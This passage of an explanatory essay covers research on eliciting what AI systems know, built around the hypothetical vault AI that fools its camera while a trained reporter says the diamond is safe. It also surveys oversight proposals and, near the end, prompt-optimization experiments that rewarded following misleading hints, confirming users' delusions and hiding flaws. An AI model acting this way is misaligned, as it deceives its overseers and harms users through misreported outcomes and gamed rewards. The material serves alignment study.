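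The result is still evidence that people can learn some of what a much stronger system has discovered for itself. The players learned the concepts from examples, so nobody had to put them into words. Teaching people this way would be harder in the vault case. Every chess example came with an answer because AlphaZero outputs its preferred move. The vault's predictor doesn't output its conclusions about the diamond, so the owners would need an honest reporter to label the examples.

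### Go, conversation and new words

The best-known case of a machine surprising experts is from a match of the board game Go, in which the program AlphaGo played a 37th move that neither its opponent, the champion Lee Sedol, nor the commentators had expected. Schut and colleagues cite the move as an example of knowledge that only a machine had.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues looked for lasting effects on human play by using a strong Go program to assess 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, move quality rose and players more often tried moves that nobody had played before. The study covers far more people than the chess study, but it compares periods, so other changes in how professionals train could have contributed. Go players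 can also test a borrowed idea by playing it.

Language models could in principle explain their ideas as well as demonstrate them. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a model should act as a tutor. Over a long conversation, it would work out what the user knows and where they are confused, and use this to help them understand the model. They imagine a chess program that detects when a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower manoeuvring, and designs puzzles slightly beyond the player's current ability.

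The tutor might also need words for concepts that no human word quite fits. In *neologism learning*, which Hewitt and others introduced in 2025, researchers add such words to a model's vocabulary. For example, a new word could stand for the model's own notion of a good answer, which might differ slightly from the meaning of the English "good". People could then use the word in conversation with the model and ask it to explain the concept.

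The chess tutor is hypothetical, and Kim and colleagues explain why such teaching would be hard to evaluate. The learner's replies shape the lesson, so no two learners get the same one, which makes it difficult to compare methods or repeat a result. Other models could stand in for the learner in some tests, but they may not have trouble with the same things as a person. If no human already has the knowledge being taught, it is also hard to confirm that the learner has understood it correctly.

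The approach depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues say that it may not be the right tool for a model that successfully deceives people, and that examining the model's internal workings may suit high-stakes uses better. They suggest combining the two methods by altering parts of a model while asking it to explain the effects, and comparing its explanations with what researchers observe.

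### Can AI assistants judge research?

Assistants that do science would have to decide which experiments are worth running, as well as check finished arguments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models make such decisions about AI safety research. For each of 92 pairs of research proposals, the model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only the labels that they felt strongly about. They estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the labels 77 percent of the time. Anthropic's model Fable 5 agreed with them 60 percent of the time.

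Someone guessing at random on 92 pairs would score between about 40 and 60 percent 95 times out of 100, so Fable 5's score was barely distinguishable from chance.

The scores may understate how well both the researchers and Fable 5 can do. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 reasoned in very little text and couldn't search the web. The labels also record researchers' preferences, and a less popular proposal might have led to a better result.

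Models do much better at finding definite mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 of the errors and the worst 30, and together they found 93. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions from the papers. This is worrying for recursive reward modelling, in which a person may rely on an assistant to notice what a report has left out. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a tool could have done well partly by raising many objections.

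### Where the answer keys run out

An experiment on human judgement needs an answer key. Researchers often use a design called *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Participants who lack expertise work with a capable but unreliable model, and experts whom they can't consult supply the correct answers. Recchia and colleagues, for example, had specialists check the questions on law, surgery and Lojban. Such an experiment can show whether people with AI help come to agree with the experts. It can't include a question that would fool the experts too, such as one about the vault attack that no human understands, because nobody would know how to mark it.

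The chess study comes closer, because its participants were among the best human experts available. But the answer key came from AlphaZero, so picking up a flaw in AlphaZero's play would also have raised the players' scores. This isn't a great worry in chess, where people can play a position out and see who wins. The vault's owners have no such result to consult. If an AI taught them to interpret the camera's clips and their answers came to match its own, they couldn't tell from the match whether it had taught them to spot the photograph or to overlook it.

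## The objection that training a model is cheaper than understanding the world

Even if the assistants are honest and people learn what they teach, the teaching may use far more computation than training the predictor did. Christiano and colleagues call this "gradient descent is more efficient than science", and it is the ARC report's first counterexample to improving human understanding.

*Gradient descent* is the standard way to train a neural network. A computer measures the error in the network's outputs, calculates which small change to each of the network's numerical weights would reduce that error, makes those changes, and repeats this many times, without anyone needing to know why a change helps.

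### The argument in six steps

1. Gradient descent moves the predictor towards whatever improves its forecasts, whether or not anyone could explain the improvement.
2. People, even with assistants, improve their picture of the world only through changes they understand, such as accepting an argument or learning from an experiment.
3. No known principle ties the cost of learning something in one of these ways to the cost of learning it in the other. Some knowledge may be cheap to acquire by training and very expensive to explain.
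4. A solution must be competitive, so it can use only a little more computation than training the predictor alone.
5. In some plausible cases, the budget will therefore run out while the predictor still knows things that nobody has managed to teach people.
6. A reporter that does its best inference in the human model, improved as far as the budget allows, will agree with every label these people give. It passes training, and later misses an attack that depends on the knowledge they lack.

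Suppose that training the vault's predictor takes 1,000 units of computation and that its owners have 100 more available. The predictor has learned to recognise three weaknesses in the camera. Assistants could explain one of them to people using 60 units and another using 30. The third depends on thousands of small effects acting together, and explaining it would take 5,000 units. The owners therefore get explanations of only the first two. Their operators stage attacks that use both weaknesses and label them correctly, and a reporter that imitates the operators scores the same as the direct translator, as in the thousand labelled episodes. Then the vault's AI exploits the third weakness, and the imitator wrongly reports that the diamond is safe.

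The report illustrates the objection with AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shape a protein folds into. Christiano and colleagues ask readers to compare training a more powerful future version of AlphaFold with training a model that can also explain, piece by piece, why a particular protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the explaining model would cost much more to train. In the extreme case, training large networks might become the best way to study biology, and people might know nothing about those networks except that they predict well. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes today's AlphaFold as having an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's.

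This comparison is a thought experiment and isn't meant to estimate how much more the explaining model would cost. In the game between builder and breaker, the breaker can defeat the proposal by showing that a gap in cost is plausible. Someone deciding how to train a real system would want to know how large the gap is and for which kinds of knowledge it appears.

### Could people learn whatever training can?

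A builder could defeat the objection with a general argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that this would be a valid move, but they don't see how the builder would make the argument. The builder can ask whether people could learn about some feature of the world by running a certain experiment or studying a certain circuit, and the breaker can answer "no" every time without contradiction.

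Enough people with enough pencils could carry out gradient descent, since it is only arithmetic. They would end up with the predictor's weights and could calculate its forecasts, but they would know no more about the diamond than before, because they wouldn't know what any of the numbers mean. Christiano and colleagues treat taking over a trained model wholesale as a separate proposal. To answer the objection, the builder has to show that changes people understand are possible and that the resources they require are limited.

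For some kinds of knowledge, science may well take fewer resources than training a model. Suppose the AI thinks in terms of atoms where people think of solid objects. Christiano and colleagues consider this an unusually good case for doing science, because people could trace how atoms make up familiar objects. A physicist who knows the law of gravity can forecast a new moon's orbit from a few observations, while a network trained from scratch would need many examples. Science is more likely to fall behind training when the knowledge can't be summarized briefly, as with many small correlations that are useful only together.

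Learning something also usually takes less work than discovering it. A student can learn in a term what took a century to work out, and the work of discovery was already done in training the predictor. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves seem to have picked up some of its ideas from a dozen or so puzzles, although the program had played a vast number of games to find them. This is some evidence against a large gap. But the researchers had discarded the concepts that a weaker program couldn't learn, so they taught the ones that were easiest to pass on.

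Christiano and colleagues expect the assistants to teach people while the predictor is still training, which could further reduce the computation needed. If the predictor and the assistants are parts of the same network, each training step improves the knowledge available to both. Early experiments on amplification are encouraging, since on some artificial problems a model that learned from its own assisted answers needed little more training than one that learned from correct answers. But those experiments relied on a short program that could already split the problems up. A training step for the vault's predictor shows only that certain changes to the weights reduced the error. To explain the improvement, an assistant still has to work out which fact about cameras or thieves made those changes useful. Sharing a network may give the assistant access to the knowledge without an explanation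 that a person could follow.

Perhaps people would have to pay for each explanation only once. The expensive weakness costs 5,000 units to explain, five times as much as training the predictor. If fifty vault owners shared the cost, each would pay 100 units, the most an owner in the example could afford. Textbooks spread the cost of ordinary science in a similar way.

Sharing explanations helps less if every new predictor learns something new. Suppose each generation of predictors costs ten times as much to train as the last, and its new knowledge costs a hundred times as much to explain as the last generation's. Explanation would then cost five times as much as training in the first generation, 50 times as much in the second and 500 times as much in the third. Nobody has measured either rate, and explanation might become cheaper relative to training as assistants improve. Somebody also has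 to pay for the first explanation before anyone can use it, and an owner who doesn't wait for it will have a working vault sooner.

### What readable models cost

Developers could instead try to make the predictor easier to explain from the start. A reader of the ARC report suggested scoring a model higher in training if its internal workings were easier for people to understand. Researchers on the project replied that this could fail for the same reason. The best forecaster might be an incomprehensible model that only unrestricted gradient descent would find, and anyone who insisted on a readable model would then get worse forecasts.

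They estimated roughly that if training the reporter costs about 10 percent as much as training the predictor, doubling the effort spent on the reporter would raise this to 20 percent, which isn't too bad. Restricting the predictor could cost far more, because it might rule out the concepts that make the predictor efficient. They accepted that the suggestion might still work in practice if the loss were small and developers agreed not to build the more dangerous kind of model.

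In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested a restriction of this kind by training language models with most of their weights forced to zero. In an ordinary, *dense* model, almost every unit influences many others, which makes it hard to find the part responsible for any one behaviour. Gao and colleagues gave sparse and dense models some simple tasks and looked for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected parts, that could still perform each task when they removed the rest of the model. The circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in dense models that predicted text about equally well.

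They also tried the reverse, removing only the few parts in the circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact. Performance on the task fell severely, so the network had been relying on those parts. They could make a circuit match the model's behaviour as closely as they liked, but only by adding more connections.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) compares single weights in sparse and dense models. In a dense model, one weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each, so an explanation that fits one collection of texts may not fit another. The paper found that people could interpret a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights one at a time in the sparse models, but not in the dense ones.

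These results show that developers can train for readability, but the 16-fold figure compares models that predict text about equally well and leaves out how much computation each needed to reach that level. The 2026 paper describes sparse models as keeping only "some" of their ability to model language, which suggests a real loss of capability. Much of the extra computation comes from multiplying by zero. If 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero and the hardware multiplies by them anyway, it does a thousand multiplications for every one that affects the answer, which would leave the predictor far from competitive.

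Gao and colleagues also train a sparse model beside an existing dense model, which they leave unchanged. They connect the two with *bridges*, simple mathematical maps that convert the activity in a layer of one model into the corresponding activity in the other. They train the sparse model and the bridges so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers still predicts text well. The vault's owners could then keep their fast predictor and study the sparse model.

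Bridges suit a limited budget better, but they don't remove the cost. A companion that captured all of the predictor's knowledge might have to be about as capable as the predictor, and so very expensive to train. One that covered only the camera would be cheaper, but the owners don't know in advance which part of the predictor's knowledge the next attack will involve. They would also have to turn the circuits they found into an understanding of the vault, and the experiments so far have been on simple tasks. A separate difficulty is that people may not already have the concepts in those circuits.

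People may not understand a system even if they can read its parts. Another reader of the ARC report proposed replacing some of a network's internal signals with ordinary language, which people could inspect. Christiano replied that the result depends on how developers train the system. If they train each part to carry out its share of a process that people understand, he considered the system safe but expected it to have significant limitations, roughly those of debate and amplification. If they train the language for whatever produces the best results, he thought the system dangerous by default. Gradient descent, unlike science, could then find readable sentences that led to good results without anyone understanding why.

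### Proofs that nobody has to understand

Finding something out is easier to separate from understanding it in mathematics than in most subjects. Suppose an AI proves a difficult conjecture and writes the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step against fixed logical rules. The computer can accept or reject the proof even if it runs to thousands of lines and uses ideas no mathematician has seen before.

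The computer can check the proof without anyone understanding it. People can therefore know that a theorem is true well before they know why, since working through a long proof until they can explain it usually takes much longer than a day. This supports the claim that finding something out and understanding it can take very different amounts of effort.

In mathematics, though, such a gap can be harmless. People don't have to trust the model about whether the theorem is true, because a sound proof checker would reject an invalid proof even from a deceptive model. They mainly have to make sure the formal statement means what they intended. That requires understanding the question, which is far easier than understanding the proof.

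A proof is also a favourable case because it is a written argument, and a mathematician can follow any single step of it. Assistants could divide it into smaller claims and explain them one by one, much as amplification would. The predictor's knowledge of a weakness in the camera, however, may exist only as a pattern across millions of weights, with no steps for anyone to follow.

Most questions about the physical world have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. The validity of a formal proof depends only on its text and on rules agreed in advance, but no agreed set of axioms implies that the diamond is on its pedestal at a particular time. Someone has to check using sensors, which a thief or the vault's own AI may have altered.

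The owners could ask for a proof about a mathematical model of the vault, for example that no sequence of commands can open the door while the alarm is off. Such proofs are useful, but they cover only what the model includes. If the model leaves out the transistor effect that no human knows about, the diamond can be gone even though the proof is valid.

Many physical predictions can be checked. Biologists can determine a protein's structure in the laboratory and compare it with AlphaFold's prediction, and anyone can wait a day to see whether a weather forecast was right. These checks compare a prediction with an observation, and the vault's predictor already passes this kind of check because it correctly predicted that the camera would show a diamond. The owners need to check whether the diamond is actually in the vault, and for that they have to understand what produced the camera image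 or get an honest report from something that does.

### Abilities that training did not supply

The argument assumes that the predictor's knowledge comes from gradient descent. Nate Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), doubted that this would hold for the most capable systems. He compared them to people, whose technological knowledge grew suddenly and accumulated in their culture rather than their genes. Someone who tracked every change evolution made to the human genome would have missed nearly all of that knowledge. An AI might likewise learn how to think from training, then gain most of its abilities by thinking.

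Soares expected this to happen suddenly, and thought that a reporter trained on the earlier system might fail just as the system became dangerous. A reporter that kept up would itself have to be very capable, and people would then have to keep it honest through the same sudden change. In his view, plans for eliciting latent knowledge avoid the hard part of the problem by assuming that abilities come mostly from the slow process of gradient descent.

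Christiano answered that he often considers other sources of ability. A model might search internally for hypotheses that fit its data. Patterns of thought might compete inside it until the ones best at gaining influence dominate. It might also reason about how to think better, or use new algorithms that bring their own risks. He thought some of these were real problems but none was clearly fatal. An internal search raises much the same difficulties as gradient descent, and he hoped similar methods would handle it. He also hoped that a model that redesigns its own thinking would try to stay aligned, if developers had succeeded in aligning it up to that point.

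His main complaint was that Soares had not described a particular computation that would keep working in new situations while the reporter attached to it stopped working. Another reader objected that describing the problem concretely may be the hardest part. A method that deals only with failures people can already describe will miss the rest. This is a fair criticism of a research programme meant to cover every plausible case, but it leaves open what researchers should work on instead.

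Soares's picture is encouraging about cost in one way that he didn't discuss. An AI that discovered the transistor effect by forming hypotheses and running tests would be doing something close to science, and it might leave notes and results that honest assistants could use, so that explaining the effect would cost little more than discovering it had. Gradient descent leaves no such notes. But an AI that keeps learning after training has no fixed stock of knowledge for people to catch up with, so its owners would have to keep paying for explanations as long as it ran. If people couldn't read its reasoning, the owners would have this continuing cost and no notes to reduce it.

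### Is computation the only obstacle?

The 2022 forum post *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* discusses the requirement that a solution be competitive. (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, the training method based on amplification.) The writer had expected the ARC report to raise a fundamental objection to debate and amplification, but found only the objection that they might need a lot of computation, and concluded that both methods were more promising than they had seemed.

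According to the post, the owners in the counterexample cause their own problem by giving the reporter too little computation to keep up with the vault's AI. A well-designed system would require enough computation for this. Alternatively, debaters could argue about what the vault should do and a human judge could choose the actions, so that no black box would choose plans.

The post illustrates its point with a scene at a yacht party. A SmartVault owner admits coming home from holiday to find the diamond gone and the vault's mechanical arm holding a photograph in front of the camera. The other guests laugh because the owner had refused to pay five times as much for a vault based on debate. A diamond owner is not affected by somebody else having a cheaper vault, so the writer asks why an honest vault has to compete on cost.

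That is a good objection to the story of the diamond, but the writer correctly suspected that Christiano and colleagues were concerned with the wider world. They say in the ARC report that if AI systems work very well by selecting plans nobody understands, there may be strong incentives to build them, and somebody may deploy them despite everyone else's best efforts. A careless diamond owner loses only a diamond, but a careless developer of very powerful AI could harm people who had paid for safer AI, so the price of safer AI matters to everybody.

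Letting debates choose the vault's actions would remove the black box, but it would also limit what the vault can do. If the best defence against a thief works for reasons that no debater can explain to a human judge, the vault won't use it. This limitation matters little if thieves are no more capable than people, but a great deal if a thief has an AI that chooses its plans purely by results.

When a reader asked Christiano whether enough computation would solve the problem, he guessed that it wouldn't, at least not without a lot more work, but said that the counterexamples become stranger and less obvious. The owners would still have a finite set of training cases and no established way to choose them. People might never discover some of the facts, however long they and their assistants worked. A very large system of people and assistants might also develop processes with aims of their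 own, which could take it over.

In another exchange, he acknowledged that the proposals based on science do seem to work with enough computation, which is why the ARC report has to stress their cost to explain what is wrong with them. These answers are compatible, since he called the other objections a mess and was looking for clearer ones. Cost is the easiest objection to state precisely. A developer willing to pay five times as much would overcome it in some cases but still face the other objections.

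He also doubted that accepting a slow solution would make the theoretical problem much easier. In the worst case, most kinds of slowdown can become arbitrarily large, so a method that needs extra time to explain things may need more time than people will ever have.

### Must the method be cheap and foolproof?

Some readers of the ARC report found it strange to discard a proposal because of a single imagined failure, and thought it more natural to ask how likely each proposal is to work. Christiano and colleagues defend their standard by arguing that ideas can be tested quickly on paper and that an ambitious goal leaves fewer ideas to search through. They also recognise two ways in which the worst case might never matter.

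Models may turn out to report what they know after fairly simple training. People may also need only weaker AI systems, which developers would train with methods such as debate and recursive reward modelling. These systems would then help humanity reach a safer position, for example by solving alignment themselves. Christiano and colleagues say that nobody they have spoken to would be content to leave the problem of eliciting latent knowledge unsolved for good. That would mean letting AI systems build a complicated factory while people had no idea whether it was making drones designed to kill everyone.

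If weaker systems are enough, the force of the objection depends on timing. Training may eventually produce systems that know things people can't understand, but this does little harm if it happens only after well-supervised systems have found a better solution. The harm is serious if the first systems capable of finding one already know a great deal that people can't follow, or if a competitor builds a stronger system in the meantime. The argument from gradient descent doesn't settle which is more likely.

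Developers might also limit incomprehensible models to narrow jobs. A network could predict how proteins fold while people kept their own understanding of what the proteins were for, and no single model would represent the whole world in a way people couldn't understand. Christiano and colleagues mention this hope but set it aside because they want a method that works even if broad, incomprehensible models prove extremely useful. They note that relying on narrow models raises subtle questions about how to combine them and how narrow each must be. A model that only predicts protein folding has little opportunity to deceive anyone about a diamond, but one that plans the defence of a building has to represent thieves, cameras and guards together.

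Shah and colleagues openly reject the worst-case standard. They assume that general capabilities won't jump suddenly in response to gradual increases in computation and research effort, although progress may become very fast in calendar time. On that assumption, a safety method only has to work for the systems that developers might build over the next several increases in scale, not for arbitrarily capable ones, and developers can test and revise it as they go. They also consider it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they concentrate on methods that developers could quickly add to current training. Approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees might not be ready in time.

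They plan to use AI systems to help people oversee systems that surpass human abilities. They would also add a second line of defence, such as monitoring a system and restricting its access, in case training produces a model with the wrong aims. This is more useful to a developer who has to act within a few years than a demand that no known method meets.

But gradual progress protects people only if they notice the early failures. Suppose the vault's AI improves slowly until it exploits a weakness just beyond what people have learned. The clip looks normal, and a reporter that imitates well-informed people reports that the diamond is safe. Because this first failure looks exactly like a success, testing and revising won't correct it. Christiano and colleagues worry about this sort of case, in which a method might stop working without a clear warning.

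Developers could test for the problem while they still understand more than the model's labellers do. They could teach a few operators about the transistor effect and keep it from everyone else. The uninformed labellers would label only episodes they understood, and the developers would train a reporter on those labels. The operators would then stage transistor attacks that the predictor could recognise and check the reporter's answers. If it usually reported the theft, that would be some evidence that simple training works. If it usually gave the answers the uninformed labellers would have given, the developers would know they couldn't rely on such a reporter beyond their own understanding. The test would replace part of the argument with a measurement, but it couldn't show how a much stronger model would behave.

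Christiano and colleagues are less strict about what they would do in practice. If they were given a powerful AI and unrealistically little time to prepare, they would use debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling to improve human understanding as far as they could, and would add episodes designed to be tricky. They think this combination may have a good chance of catching many bad reporters. Without further research, though, they are pessimistic about large models that have learned to carry out their own searches.

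They would also add *regularisation*, a penalty in training that favours some solutions over others that fit the labels equally well. They believe some form of it is necessary because better labels alone don't rule out every imitator. One option is to penalise a reporter for the computation it uses, and teaching people more could make that penalty more effective. An imitator has to check every episode for each new kind of trick that operators learn to stage and label, while the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. People could then benefit from learning part of what the predictor knows, even if learning all of it would never be practical.

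## Having people adopt the model's own picture of the world

If gradient descent acquires knowledge more cheaply than people do by science, people could let an optimiser choose what they should believe. Christiano and colleagues make this the builder's next proposal in the ARC report. It has three steps:

1. Consider all the changes that people could make to their picture of the world.
2. Train a model that takes any such change and works out what people, with their AI assistants, would forecast after making it.
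3. Search for the change that leads to the best forecasts.

People then adopt the winning change, use it to operate the vault, and label the resulting episodes. This method is called *imitative generalization*.

Nobody has written the human model down as a Bayes net, so in practice a "change" is a piece of information that would lead people to forecast differently if they read it and took it as true. The search doesn't have to explain why the information is true. For example, the camera's third weakness was too much work to explain, but an optimiser might find a table of voltage patterns after which the camera keeps showing an old picture, long before anybody could explain the table. People who used the table would make better forecasts, and operators could use it to stage attacks and label them correctly. A reporter limited to what people had learned by doing science would get those labels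 wrong.

The builder hopes to give people the best picture of the world that an optimiser can find with the compute it takes to train the predictor. Christiano and colleagues consider this even more speculative than debate and amplification.

### The prior and the likelihood

Christiano devised the method, and Beth Barnes explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). Barnes regards it as more a research proposal than an algorithm, because serious questions about it remain open.

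Let *D* be a large set of questions with known answers, and *D′* a set of new questions without answers. People can't study all of *D*. They can, however, read some instructions or background information *z* and make two kinds of judgement about it. The *prior* is how plausible they find *z* before looking at the data. The *likelihood* is how probable they find an answer *y* to a question *x*, assuming that *z* is true. The search looks for the *z* that maximises

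log Prior(*z*) + Σ log *L*(*y* | *x*, *z*),

where *L* is the likelihood and the sum runs over every question and answer in *D*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to its prior times the likelihood of each answer, if the answers are independent given the hypothesis. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The winner, *z\**, is therefore the hypothesis that people would find most probable if they could take all of *D* into account. In the full version, *z* can also express uncertainty, and the first term then measures how far *z* departs from people's prior beliefs.

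Asking people about every *z* and every question would take far too long, so models learn to imitate their judgements:

1. People judge how plausible various candidates for *z* are, and how probable various answers are given each candidate. One model learns to predict the first kind of judgement and another the second. People find it easier to compare two candidates than to put a number on one, so in practice they would make comparisons.
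2. An optimiser searches for the *z* with the highest total score according to these models.
3. As the search moves to new candidates, people judge some of those too, and the models train on the new judgements.
4. People use *z\** to answer a sample of the questions in *D′*. A final model learns to imitate them and answers the rest.

The name comes from the last step. A network trained on *D* alone would have to generalize to questions of a different kind, and nobody controls how it does so. Here people do the generalizing, using *z\**, and the final model only has to imitate them on questions drawn from the same set as its training examples.

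Rare failures could still get through. A model that gives disastrous answers at random, on average once in 10,000 questions, has about a 90 percent chance of answering 1,000 training questions without giving one, and a 63 percent chance of giving at least one in the next 10,000. Christiano accepts that something else has to deal with such failures. He argues that without a method like this, people wouldn't know which answers were bad, so no amount of testing would help.

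One could also train a predictor to explain its forecasts and penalise explanations that sound suspicious, but nothing would force those explanations to match the reasoning behind the forecasts. In imitative generalization, *z* is scored only on the forecasts that people make with it, so a pleasant story scores badly if it doesn't help them forecast.

### Three rules for recognising a husky

Barnes illustrates the method with people who know what dogs look like but can't name the breeds. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, while some of the new photographs show huskies on grass. A network trained in the ordinary way might learn that a picture with a white lower half shows a husky. That rule fits the labelled photographs as well as a description of the dog would, but it would miss the huskies on grass.

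The scores below are invented to show how the formula chooses between rules. They use natural logarithms, so scores nearer to zero are better.

| Rule in *z* | Log prior | Summed log likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | −5 | −20 | −25 |
| A husky is any picture with a white lower half | −12 | −20 | −32 |
| An opaque numerical rule that predicts better | −10 | −8 | −18 |

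The first two rules predict the labels equally well, so the prior decides between them. Their log priors differ by 7, which makes the rule about the wolf-like dog about 1,100 times as probable as the rule about the white background. The prior reflects people's knowledge that a breed's name depends on the animal and not on the ground under it. A labeller who reads the first rule and sees a husky on grass will probably name it correctly.

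Yet the third rule wins, by the same margin of 7. People find this opaque rule less plausible than the first, the wolf-like dog, but its better predictions outweigh that. If the likelihoods come from 40 photographs, people give the correct label an average log probability of −0.5 per photograph using the first rule and −0.2 using the third. With only ten photographs, the totals would be −10 and −12, and the first rule would win. The third rule is ahead from the 17th photograph on, and its lead keeps growing. A prior can decide between rules that predict equally well, however much data there is, but a rule that keeps predicting better will eventually overtake one that people find more plausible.

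People could give the prior more weight, but they would then be accepting worse forecasts in exchange for a rule they understand, a trade-off the method was supposed to avoid. If they keep the opaque rule, they may only be able to use it to name breeds.

### Text or an annotated network

The husky rules are sentences, but sentences are poorly suited to expressing everything a large network learns. Text is also discrete, so an optimiser has no gradient to follow. People could propose instructions or vary existing ones, and a model could learn to imitate their proposals to guide the search. The limits of language are harder to get round. Most people recognise a breed more easily from a few pictures than from a description. Pictures could be added to *z* for dogs, because people see well, but Barnes points out that it is much less clear what would help someone follow instructions about how proteins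 fold.

Barnes instead proposes letting *z* be a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. For example, the notes might list neuron 327 as a detector of dogs' ears and the last neuron as a detector of huskies. The optimiser adjusts the weights and the notes together, and it can start from a network already trained on *D*. People label a photograph by running the network. If the notes are right, people can also answer other questions by looking at which detectors are active.

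The advantage is clearest for a blind person who has to label photographs. With text alone, they would have to calculate where the edges are, pixel by pixel. If they had an annotated network, they could learn that the detectors for pointed ears and a fluffy coat are active, and treat the rest as a black box.

But the notes can be wrong without lowering the likelihood. If a note calls the snow detector a husky detector, the network labels the training photographs exactly as before. Only the prior can reveal the mistake. Someone who traced the connections might find that snow activates the "husky" output without any input from ears, tail or coat, and judge the notes implausible. The prior therefore has to account for how well the notes fit the network's structure, so people need to understand much of that structure. Barnes doesn't know what kind of notes would let people do this for a whole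 network, or give them access to everything it has learned.

Christiano first imagined a text far larger than the network, but later thought *z* would have to resemble the network. The weights already compress what the network learned from *D*, and *z* only has to perform as well as they do.

### Reading a network that already exists

With an annotated network, the proposal resembles *microscope AI*, in which people train a network, study what it has learned, and use only that knowledge. The network never gives advice or chooses an action. In Barnes's summary, this is safer because people don't deploy anything resembling an agent and can examine each piece of knowledge before using it. They therefore wouldn't unknowingly rely on a concept that would fail in new situations, or on a search process with its own objective.

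Microscope AI trains a network first and then extracts knowledge from it, as Schut and colleagues did with chess concepts from AlphaZero. Imitative generalization instead searches from the start only among representations that people can use. Both fail if what the network knows has no such representation.

There is some evidence that extraction works for pictures. According to Barnes, the researchers who built OpenAI's Microscope, a collection of images showing what activates each significant neuron in several vision networks, learned a lot from it about telling dog breeds apart. But people are good at seeing and already had the concept of a dog, so an image of what activates a neuron in a network that forecasts voltages doesn't help them in the same way.

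A model could also describe itself, so that people would not have to study its internals. In 2026 Anthropic introduced *introspection adapters*, which train language models to describe the behaviours they have learned. The researchers first give copies of a model known behaviours so they can check the descriptions. When no one knows the right answer, though, people have to trust the model's description, just as they would have to trust a reporter. Microscope AI avoids that dependence but requires much more work from people.

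### Instructions too long to read

Whatever its form, a *z* that competes with a large predictor will be enormous. If it ran to a trillion words, someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 7,600 years to finish it. Without help, people could use only a few pages of it, and they would forecast no better than someone who had skimmed a briefing.

This is why the proposal still needs debate or amplification. Suppose *z* is a library of facts and rules of thumb, and the question is what the camera will show after a certain sequence of voltage dips. Two debaters argue about what to forecast *if everything in the library is true*. Each cites the passages that help its case, and the judge reads only those. The library doesn't have to be written out in full, because another model can produce any part on request. It starts from a broad outline and breaks each item into simpler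 ones until a person can read them. If each item breaks into ten, any one of a trillion words can be reached from the outline in twelve steps.

Many useful facts are patterns spread across all of the training data. A good *z* records such a pattern once. Debaters who relied on the raw data instead might have to go back through the entire training set in the middle of a debate to establish the pattern, and do it again for the next question.

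The prior is also harder to judge for a whole library. People can say whether one claim about transistors sounds plausible, but a library contains millions of claims that may support or contradict one another, so nobody can score them separately and add up the results. The search needs only comparisons, which helps, because assistants can ask whether changing one passage makes the whole library more or less plausible. But a claim in one volume may conflict with a claim in another, and finding such conflicts is the kind of task human debaters failed at when they faced obfuscated arguments.

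Human priors fill this role because people have nothing better to use, though some readers doubted that they should be used this way, given how often people misjudge even simple claims. If people and their assistants concluded that a network's built-in preferences were more reliable than people's own, people could adopt those preferences as their prior.

### Is imitating a reader harder than forecasting?

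The method might lose the saving it was designed for. An ordinary predictor only has to learn to forecast *y* from *x*. Imitative generalization has to learn what *people* would forecast from *x* after reading *z*, for each *z* that the search tries. A model of a person reading about voltage dips has to capture how that person understands the text and where they go wrong, which isn't necessary for forecasting what the camera will show.

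Christiano named three reasons the method could be uncompetitive. Finding a good *z* may be much harder than fitting a network's weights, imitating people who use *z* may be much harder than forecasting directly, and doing both at once may add further difficulty.

Christiano replied that the imitating model only has to be accurate for values of *z* close to the current best one, which may not be much harder than ordinary forecasting. He also suggested that the optimiser can avoid searching through long texts if a model first learns how people come up with hypotheses and represents each one as a short list of numbers, which the optimiser then adjusts. This works if learning how people explore takes fairly little compute, and if searching among their hypotheses is easier than searching among all networks. Christiano found both assumptions plausible. He regarded the difficulty as a concrete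 problem in machine learning, and was fairly optimistic that researchers could solve problems of that kind unless they turned out to be impossible.

These replies give reasons to try the method but don't estimate the resources it would need. The objection is weaker for an annotated network than for text. When people forecast by running the network in *z*, imitating their forecasts takes little more computation than running the same network. The demanding part is then learning to judge whether the notes are right. In the ARC report, Christiano and colleagues set such technical difficulties aside because they think the method would face an important obstacle even if researchers overcame them all.

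### Searching for better prompts

In the closest experiments, researchers search for a better *prompt*, the written instructions a language model receives before its task, and leave the model's weights unchanged. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) did this in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*. A commenter on the work pointed out its strong resemblance to imitative generalization, but knew of no experiments on that proposal itself.

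Biddulph and Carroll used a method called GEPA. One language model answers many questions under the current prompt, and a reward function scores the answers. A second model reads the answers and their scores, then writes a new prompt. GEPA repeats this and keeps the prompts that score best.

The researchers deliberately chose rewards that a model could exploit. In one task, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint towards a wrong answer, and the model earned reward for following it. In another, the model earned reward for confirming users' delusions, but only if records of past conversations showed that the users trusted AI advice uncritically. In the third, the model had to build chains of words and criticise its own work, and it could lose reward by admitting a flaw.

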